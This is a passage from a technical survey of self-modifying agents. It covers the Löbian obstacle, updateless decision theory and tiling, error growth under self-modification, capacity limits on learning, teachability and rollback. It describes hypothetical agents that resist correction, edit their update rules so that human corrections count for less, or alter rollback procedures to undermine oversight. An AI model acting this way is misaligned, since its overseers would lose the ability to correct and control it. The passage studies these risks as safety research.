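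The other difficulty is that the machine must also reason about its current version. To prove a target theorem, it has to prove an upper limit on what it could achieve by continuing as it is. But it cannot prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory is inconsistent, it proves everything, including a target theorem for the best possible rewrite, and the searcher might happen to propose that rewrite. The machine cannot rule out this possibility, so it cannot prove that any switch is better than waiting.

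One reply is that the machine compares the old design with the new one, so whatever it cannot prove about both may cancel out. This is true for some rewrites. Suppose a rewrite gives the chess program a faster solver, and the program can prove that, with or without it, its proof searcher will make the same later rewrites at the same times, with the same effect on its rewards. Those later rewrites may be good, bad or the result of an inconsistency, but they add the same amount to both sides of the target theorem, so the program only needs to prove that the faster solver earns more reward in the meantime.

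Less cancels if the rewrite affects the searcher, as with Schmidhuber's faster subroutine. Finding the same proofs sooner is better only if the rewrites they lead to are improvements, since a harmful rewrite does more damage the earlier it happens. To know that they are, the machine has to trust its future proofs. If the new searcher would find different proofs from the old one, even less cancels.

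The reply also leaves an odd asymmetry. A machine might accept a new design by comparing it with its own, yet be unable to justify building a separate machine of the same design to do a job, because that requires estimating what the separate machine will achieve. So the Gödel machine can still make rewrites whose benefit does not depend on the quality of later proofs, but a machine meant to improve its own reasoning will also need rewrites whose benefit does.

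### Keeping the checker fixed

A designer could also avoid the question by splitting the program in two. The outer program is fixed, so it never has to approve a successor to itself. It holds the theory and the utility function, and searches for proofs that a new inner program would do better than the present one. The inner program acts in the world and can modify itself without restriction.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies a design of this kind to a tower of interpreters like that of 3-Lisp. A program may change its interpreter's rule for procedure calls only if it supplies a proof that the change is a "conservative extension", which leaves the meaning of existing programs intact. A small trusted program checks the proof. It accepts a rule that lets a number multiply its arguments, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, because (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a rule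 that doubles every numerical result. It would also reject take_over, which changed the score of a lost game from 0 to 1.

The policy that defines what counts as acceptable can also change, but only through a gate one level up. This ordering resembles the chain of theories, in which each theory justifies trust in the one below. However, Amin's proofs are easier to produce than a target theorem. They concern the change itself, and the same trusted checker will examine the next change, so nobody has to predict whether later proofs will be true.

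The checker, like any fixed part, cannot improve itself. If the inner program can damage the hardware that runs the outer one, the outer program has to consider what will happen to its own later decisions, and so again has to ask whether it can trust them.

### Does the obstacle belong to proof?

Some critics think we can learn little about real agents from the Löbian obstacle. Programmers routinely prove useful facts about programs, even though no method works for all programs, and a critic can ask why self-modifying agents should be different. MIRI itself thinks real-world agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning.

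Soares and Fallenstein reply that people use formal methods where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and that an agent might do the same before making a dangerous change to itself. They add that many of the obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. The button example supports this reply better than Löb's theorem does, because its reasoning uses only logic that a probabilistic agent would also have. But it is only a warning about careless trust, and it leaves open whether agents that maximise expected utility can have justified trust in themselves.

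Abram Demski, who works on this question, has lost interest in the Löbian approach. Demski expects that probabilistic results can be strong enough, with less suspicious-looking solutions, and considers expected utility a better description of how agents choose. Demski would also rather prove that a whole system has a safe property and will keep it than require the agent to prove that each action is safe. Demski thinks Löb's theorem may still help explain how agents can cooperate.

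### Trust between maximisers of expected utility

Under the definition in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), an agent trusts another agent, or its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify that agent given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them trusts its later selves. Trust is always relative to a particular list of available modifications.

Many agents would not trust a successor that reasons as they do, for reasons unrelated to logic. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the toss, committing to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. After heads, an agent that updates on what it has seen considers only the $10 loss and refuses. Such an agent would therefore gain by rewriting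 itself, before the toss, into one that pays.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive. The agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. It calculates all expected values with its original probabilities, p. Demski and colleagues study two versions.

The later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy with the highest expected utility at once. Its tiling theorem makes one assumption, that utility depends only on the agent's effective behavior and not on whether the agent rewrote itself to produce it. Any policy that includes rewrites then has a counterpart without them that behaves identically and has the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Some fairness assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since an environment could punish agents that don't rewrite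 themselves. But the theorem hardly involves trust, because a single calculation settles in advance what the agent will do in every situation, which violates the Vingean principle.

The earlier version, UDT 1.0, picks one action at a time:

π*(o) = the action a with the highest E_p(u | π*(o) = a).

An agent that chooses one action at a time is uncertain about its other choices. This is more realistic than choosing a whole policy at once, but it can lead to worse results. Suppose the agent has to press a button twice and forgets its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes it pressed red the first time, it will press red again, although pressing green twice would have been better. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself into one that chooses whole policies, so a tiling theorem has to assume that these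 situations do not arise.

The main theorem allows only small rewrites. Each one fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response must not be a further rewrite. Suppose a chess program could play a certain opening move and at the same time fix its reply in a later endgame to "offer a draw". The theorem shows that it has no reason to:

1. **Fairness.** The rewrite is worth the same as playing the opening move without it, on the supposition that the program will offer a draw in the endgame anyway.
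2. This is worth no more than the best possible pair of opening move and endgame reply, where the opening move involves no rewrite.
3. **Faith in joint argmax.** The program expects at least as much from the best opening move together with "whatever reply a search for the best pair would pick", even if it does not know which reply that is.
4. **Action coordination.** The program is certain that the reply that looks best by itself is also the reply in the best pair.
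5. **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The program is certain that it will pick the reply that looks best by itself. The supposition about its reply therefore tells it nothing new, and what remains is the ordinary value of the best opening move without a rewrite.

The rewrite is therefore worth no more than the best action that leaves the program unchanged. The program needs only the rule that will produce its endgame reply, whereas UDT 1.1 needs the reply itself.

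Step 3 plays the same role as the schema did for proof-based agents. It assumes that the successor's choice is as good as the best one available, whereas the schema assumed that whatever the successor proves is true. Demski and colleagues regard this assumption as a weakness. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The theorem also needs probabilities that can refer to themselves, because the program has expectations about its own expectations. Christiano and colleagues' logic might supply these, but no computer can run it, so the result would still be unrealistic.

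There is still no theory of an agent that has not finished thinking. Demski and colleagues begin with logical induction, but its early probabilities can be almost anything, and an updateless agent is supposed to keep using its original ones. The agent may therefore honour very foolish commitments that it would have made in its first second of thought. Earlier work by Demski and Martín Soto combined logical induction with updatelessness, but the resulting decision theory was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

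### Trust that comes with learning

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the third step. Suppose the program overestimates the best pair by at most ε relative to what it expects its own search to achieve. This error does not grow in the rest of the argument, so the program prefers a rewrite by at most ε. If the program faces the same kind of choice repeatedly and learns from the rewards, its average error tends to zero, and so does its average preference for rewriting itself.

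The program has to learn the value of every option that matters. One version of the result assumes that the program's choices in different situations are independent in a certain sense. Another drops this assumption but has the program commit to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, while spending a shrinking share of its time on these experiments. The program never has to try an irreversible rewrite, because under the fairness assumption a rewrite that fixes the endgame reply is worth the same as giving that reply without the rewrite. The program can therefore learn the rewrite's value by playing.

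This argument covers only successors that differ from the original program in one response and otherwise share its beliefs. *Tiling Without Omniscience* leaves open the case that matters most for a program about to install a better way of reasoning, in which the successor forms its own probabilities. The argument would then have to start over with two sets of beliefs.

An average error that tends to zero also allows occasional large errors. Suppose the program overvalues a rewrite by 0.5 in rounds 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and judges correctly in all the others. Its average error over 1,000 rounds is 0.002. But if it makes a permanent change to itself in round 100, it has replaced the program that would have judged correctly in round 101.

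## Whether stability survives imperfect reasoning

The stability theorem for realistic agents assumes that the first policy is exactly optimal, a condition that no practical chess program meets. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that, for some kinds of error, an agent slightly worse than optimal loses only slightly more through its rewrites, but that this does not hold for another kind.

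### Four kinds of small error

Tětek and colleagues keep Everitt and colleagues' model, in which each action also names the policy for the next step. They consider four ways in which an agent can fall short:

- **Suboptimal choices.** The agent is an "ε-optimizer", which means that the action it picks is worth at most ε less than the best one.
- **A slightly wrong goal.** At every step, the agent's utility function is within ε of the correct one.
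- **A wrong world model.** Whatever the agent does next, the probability it gives to any set of possible percepts is within ε of the true probability.
- **A wrong discount factor.** The agent uses γ where the correct factor, Γ, is larger, so it cares too little about the future.

The last three agents optimise perfectly but from faulty knowledge. In each case, the loss at step t is the difference between what the agent will earn from then on and what it could have earned from the same situation, with no discount for the steps already passed.

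| Error | Limit on the loss at step t | With γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choices | ε/γ^(t−1), but never more than 1/(1 − γ) | 0.1 at step 1 and 6.8 at step 41, if ε = 0.1 |
| Wrong goal | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step, if ε = 0.01 |
| Wrong world model | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 at every step, if ε = 0.01 |
| Wrong discount factor | a formula in γ and Γ, given below | 87 out of a possible 100 at every step, if Γ = 0.99 |

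In the first three rows the most an agent can earn is 10. Only the first limit depends on t.

### How a small error grows

The proof for suboptimal choices is short. Suppose that at step t the policy in force will earn δ less, on average, than the first policy would. Seen from step 1, that loss is t − 1 steps away, so it counts for only γ^(t−1)δ. The first choice was within ε of the best, so γ^(t−1)δ ≤ ε, and therefore

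δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1).

With ε = 0 the loss is zero, which gives back the theorem for exactly optimal agents. With any larger ε, the tolerated loss grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 it grows as follows:

| Step | 1 | 11 | 21 | 31 | 41 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated loss | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 2.36 | 6.77 | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to these figures. In chess terms, it is a series of programs, each of which names the next as its successor. The first 44 always play good moves, worth 1 each, and err only in their choice of successor. All the later ones play bad moves, worth 0. Measured from step 1, the loss from the bad play that begins at step 45 is 10 × 0.9^44 = 0.097, which is within the first program's limit of 0.1. Measured from step 2, the loss is 0.108, so the second program exceeds that limit. By step 45 the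 loss is total.

The damage can also come early if it is unlikely enough. In an example adapted from the paper, one percept has a 1% chance of following the first move. The agent may name a successor that plays badly forever after that percept, because the expected loss is only 0.01 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.09. The limits in the table therefore apply to the average over possible histories, and a single history can go much worse.

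Tětek and colleagues contrast this with an agent that cannot modify itself, whose loss stays within ε. This contrast depends on such an agent staying within ε in every situation it meets. A fixed policy that only had to be within ε at the start could also act well for 44 steps and badly afterwards. Self-modification matters because it lets an agent replace the procedure that was keeping its errors small.

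How serious this is depends on why the designer discounts the future. If the designer cares about step 45 only a hundredth as much as about step 1, little has gone wrong. But designers often discount to make planning manageable, and then they care about a loss that barely shows in the agent's measure. A more patient agent deteriorates more slowly. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the tolerated loss reaches its maximum, now 100, at step 689.

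### Why wrong knowledge does not compound

An agent that optimises perfectly but has faulty knowledge chooses the best action according to that knowledge after every history. By the original stability theorem, its successors do too, so self-modification adds nothing to the loss caused by the faulty knowledge.

If an agent's estimates of policies are never wrong by more than e, it loses at most 2e, because it may overrate the policy it picks by e and underrate the best one by e. If the agent has a wrong goal, an error of ε at every step adds up to e = ε/(1 − γ), which gives the limit in the table.

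Errors in a world model accumulate within a single forecast. If each step's prediction can be off by 1%, a ten-step forecast can be off by about 10%. But the agent makes a new forecast at every step from what has actually happened, so its forecasts do not get worse the longer it runs.

For a wrong discount factor, let k be the smallest whole number for which γ^k is at most one half. The limit is

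(Γ^k + Γ^(k−1) − 1)/(1 − Γ) − (Γ/γ)^(k−1) · (γ^k + γ^(k−1) − 1)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, k is 7, so the first seven steps carry more than half of the total weight. Suppose a program must choose between a utility of 1 per step for seven steps, then nothing, and a utility of 0 for seven steps, then 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, the first option is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8, so the program takes the first. With the correct factor of 0.99, the first is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2.

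A constant limit can therefore still be very high. The measure also leaves out opportunities the agent has already destroyed. From step 8 on, the impatient program's loss is zero because nothing better is left to choose.

For an agent with all four faults, Tětek and colleagues add the four limits, and the total grows exponentially if the agent's choices are at all suboptimal. They note that changing the agent's discount factor, γ, can sometimes improve the combined guarantee. For example, a higher γ slows the exponential growth but raises the limits for a wrong goal and a wrong world model.

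### The worst case and the usual case

All these limits describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues state that not every such agent will do this badly. The series of chess programs is contrived. If a program makes small random errors, there is no obvious reason for them all to occur together in one distant collapse. The model also lets the agent rewrite anything at any time, with nobody to correct it.

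They also worked out what happens when errors in the goals or the world model are random. In one simple environment, the average loss from a randomly wrong utility function is ε/(2(1 − γ)), a quarter of the worst case. They have no such result for suboptimal choices. They suspect that more realistic models would show similar growth, but leave that analysis to later work. They have proved that near-optimal behaviour at the start guarantees almost nothing about behaviour much later.

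### Edits that outrun the data

The limit for a wrong world model takes ε as given, because rewrites in this formal model do not affect the agent's beliefs. A real agent might rewrite the way it learns, and ε could then grow. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study this possibility in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (also titled *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*). The tension is that an edit can raise an agent's present utility while weakening its ability to learn from limited data.

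Their main concept is capacity, the largest number of examples for which a family of rules can fit every possible set of answers. Suppose a chess program predicts from its lead in material whether it will win. Rules of the form "a win if the lead is at least k" can fit the result of any one game. They cannot fit every pair of results, such as a win with a lead of 1 and a loss with a lead of 3, so their capacity is 1. If the program instead uses polynomials of degree 30 in the lead, its capacity is 31. It can then fit any results of 31 games with different leads, even results chosen by coin toss, so a perfect fit to those games is no evidence about the next one.

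The theorem concerns every rule in every family that the agent's edits could ever reach. Learning is reliable if, whatever the source of the examples, some finite number of them is enough to bring the agent close to the best rule available to it, with high probability. Wang and colleagues prove that reliable learning survives self-modification if and only if this whole collection of rules has finite capacity. If the capacity is at most K, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error measured on m examples is within

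c · √((K + log(1/δ))/m)

of the true error for all the rules at once, where c is a constant. In the other direction, the number of examples an agent needs grows at least in proportion to capacity, so with unlimited capacity no number is enough.

The first version of the theorem limited the capacity of each family separately, and a revision limits the capacity of the whole collection. This matters because an agent that can move among infinitely many families can fit anything, even if each family contains only one rule and so has a capacity of zero.

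Wang and colleagues also show how an agent could cross the boundary. Suppose its utility function rewards both fit to the data and capacity, and there is always an edit available that adds at least one unit of capacity and still fits the data. Every such edit provably raises present utility, so an agent that requires proof of immediate gain will accept all of them, and its capacity will grow without limit.

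Without the bonus, an agent may still cross the boundary, but the theorem no longer implies that it will. The acceptance rule is also based only on immediate utility. A Gödel machine instead compares utility over its remaining lifetime with and without the rewrite, so if its axioms described the harm to its learning, that harm would count against the rewrite.

The theorem requires independent examples from one unchanging source, but a chess program that changes its style also changes the positions it meets. An agent that crosses the boundary loses a guarantee, but it may still learn well. Large neural networks often predict well with far more capacity than would be advisable under this theory. Wang and colleagues reply that an agent that keeps expanding accumulates risk with every edit, but they argue this without proving it.

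### Refusing gains smaller than the error

Their remedy is a "Two-Gate" rule (different from Cai and colleagues' rule of the same name). The agent accepts an edit only if the new rules stay inside a fixed collection of capacity K and the error on a separate validation set falls by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error, and τ is a safety margin.

Suppose ε is 0.03 and τ is 0.01. A chess program that mispredicts 30% of the validation games can accept an edit only if it lowers that figure to 23% or less. The old version's true error could be as low as 27% and the new version's as high as 26%, so the new version is better by at least τ. With high probability, this holds for every edit the agent accepts. The agent can also reuse the same validation examples, because ε applies to all the rules in the collection at once, as long as the designer fixes the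 collection and the thresholds before looking at those examples.

This reply does come with a proof, which holds if the theorem's assumptions about the data are met and the agent cannot loosen the gate. But the agent refuses many real improvements and stops improving fairly soon. Each accepted edit reduces the true error by at least τ. If τ is 5 points, a program that starts with an error of 40%, in a collection whose best rule has an error of 10%, can accept at most six edits.

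The rule also needs a lot of data. An early version of the paper reports a simulation in which learners could raise the degree of a polynomial model step by step, up to 30. They had 150 training examples and 60 validation examples, with 35% of the labels deliberately wrong. The Two-Gate learner accepted a few early edits and then stopped. Learners with looser rules kept adding complexity and did worse on new data.

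The simulation used K = 31, an allowed risk of 0.05 and c = 0.10, which makes ε about 0.075. The theory guarantees only that some value of c works. If c were 1, ε would be 0.75 and the gate would require the error rate to fall by more than 1.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the gate would never accept anything. Reducing ε to 0.05 with c = 1 would take about 13,600 validation examples. The simulation is therefore evidence that a cautious threshold helps, but the proved guarantee may not cover the threshold it used.

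### Limiting how much edits may change

A designer could instead limit the size of edits, but the limit has to apply to their total. Limiting each edit separately is not enough, because in the theorem about the capacity bonus, edits that add one unit each still lead to unlimited capacity.

Wang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for agents that change their training procedure but keep the same family of rules. In gradient descent, each update moves the parameters by an amount proportional to a step size. The sum of all the step sizes is the "step-mass", M. On average, the true error exceeds the training error by at most

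(2LG/m) · M · e^(βM),

where m is the number of training examples, L and G limit how steeply the loss can change, and β limits how quickly that steepness can change. If β is 1, raising M from 1 to 2 makes the limit about 5.4 times as large.

An agent with a small step-mass can't move far from where it started, even when it has much to learn. The proof also requires the agent to choose its step sizes independently of the particular training examples. This excludes an agent that rewrites its training procedure in response to how its training is going, though making such changes is probably the main reason to let an agent rewrite the procedure.

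The natural response to Tětek and colleagues' problem is to limit each successor's errors. If every program in the series had to be within 0.1 of the best, judged from the step at which it takes over, the second program would fail the test, and the loss could never exceed 0.1. This follows from the definition of an ε-optimizer. The limit is hard to enforce, because the agent would have to judge each successor in every situation it might meet, using the same imperfect reasoning. Tětek and colleagues similarly point out that when an agent knows its own error limit, its deliberation about that limit is subject to the same errors.

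### From learning to correction

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, apply the tension to safety. They call an agent "teachable" if, after any series of edits that its designers permit, it can still take in corrections and apply them generally. A realistic agent resists correction because its present goal gives it a reason to. They are concerned instead with an agent that has no such motive but can no longer learn from correction.

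Suppose the designer of the chess program marks 20 of its moves as unsporting. If the program has little capacity, it can fit these verdicts only by changing how it plays in similar positions. With much more capacity, it can store them as 20 exceptions, otherwise play as before, and still pass a test on those 20 positions. An agent might also edit its update rule so that human corrections count for less and less while game results keep their full weight.

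The paper contains no new theorem. It relies on the earlier result about capacity, and argues that agents will tend to become less teachable because corrections can reduce the utility they expect. Two small experiments illustrate the idea. One compared a learner that stopped at a step-mass of 2.40 with one that continued to 5.76:

| | Stopped early | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
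| Accuracy on shifted data | 0.369 ± 0.058 | 0.370 ± 0.053 |
| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |

The other experiment gave both learners the same corrective training. Accuracy on new correction examples rose by 0.0050 ± 0.0039 for the learner that had stopped early and by 0.0044 ± 0.0033 for the one that had continued. The differences are in the direction Wang and colleagues predict, but all are smaller than the reported spreads. Also, one learner only trained for longer than the other, and neither modified itself to avoid correction.

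The paper's practical proposals are also unproved. An agent could refuse edits that make it respond less to a standard set of corrections, or keep part of its network in reserve so that ordinary training cannot use it up. Both reduce performance somewhat, which Wang and colleagues accept so that the agent can be corrected later.

### Undoing edits

If bad edits are hard to recognise in advance, a designer may prefer to make them reversible. This works very well in the series of chess programs, where restoring the first program at step 45 gives another 44 steps of good play. A designer who restored it every 44 steps would never see a bad move.

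That example makes rollback look easier than it is, because the designer knows when the decline begins. The programs play perfectly until step 45, so testing their moves before then would reveal no reason to restore an earlier version. A fault that grows slowly, or affects only rare positions, might go unnoticed for much longer. The designer also has to store old versions, and restoring one discards any good edits made after it.

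Pu and colleagues want changes to remain reversible as they accumulate, and warn that a system able to modify its rollback procedure may undermine human oversight. They cite another recent survey that found little evidence so far of successful repair across successive versions of a system. Wang and colleagues propose a related repair for a system that has become too hard to correct, which is to add fresh capacity or reset part of its network. They do not prove that this restores the system's ability to learn.

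Rollback also restores only the program, so it cannot undo a faulty version's actions, such as resigning a winning game.
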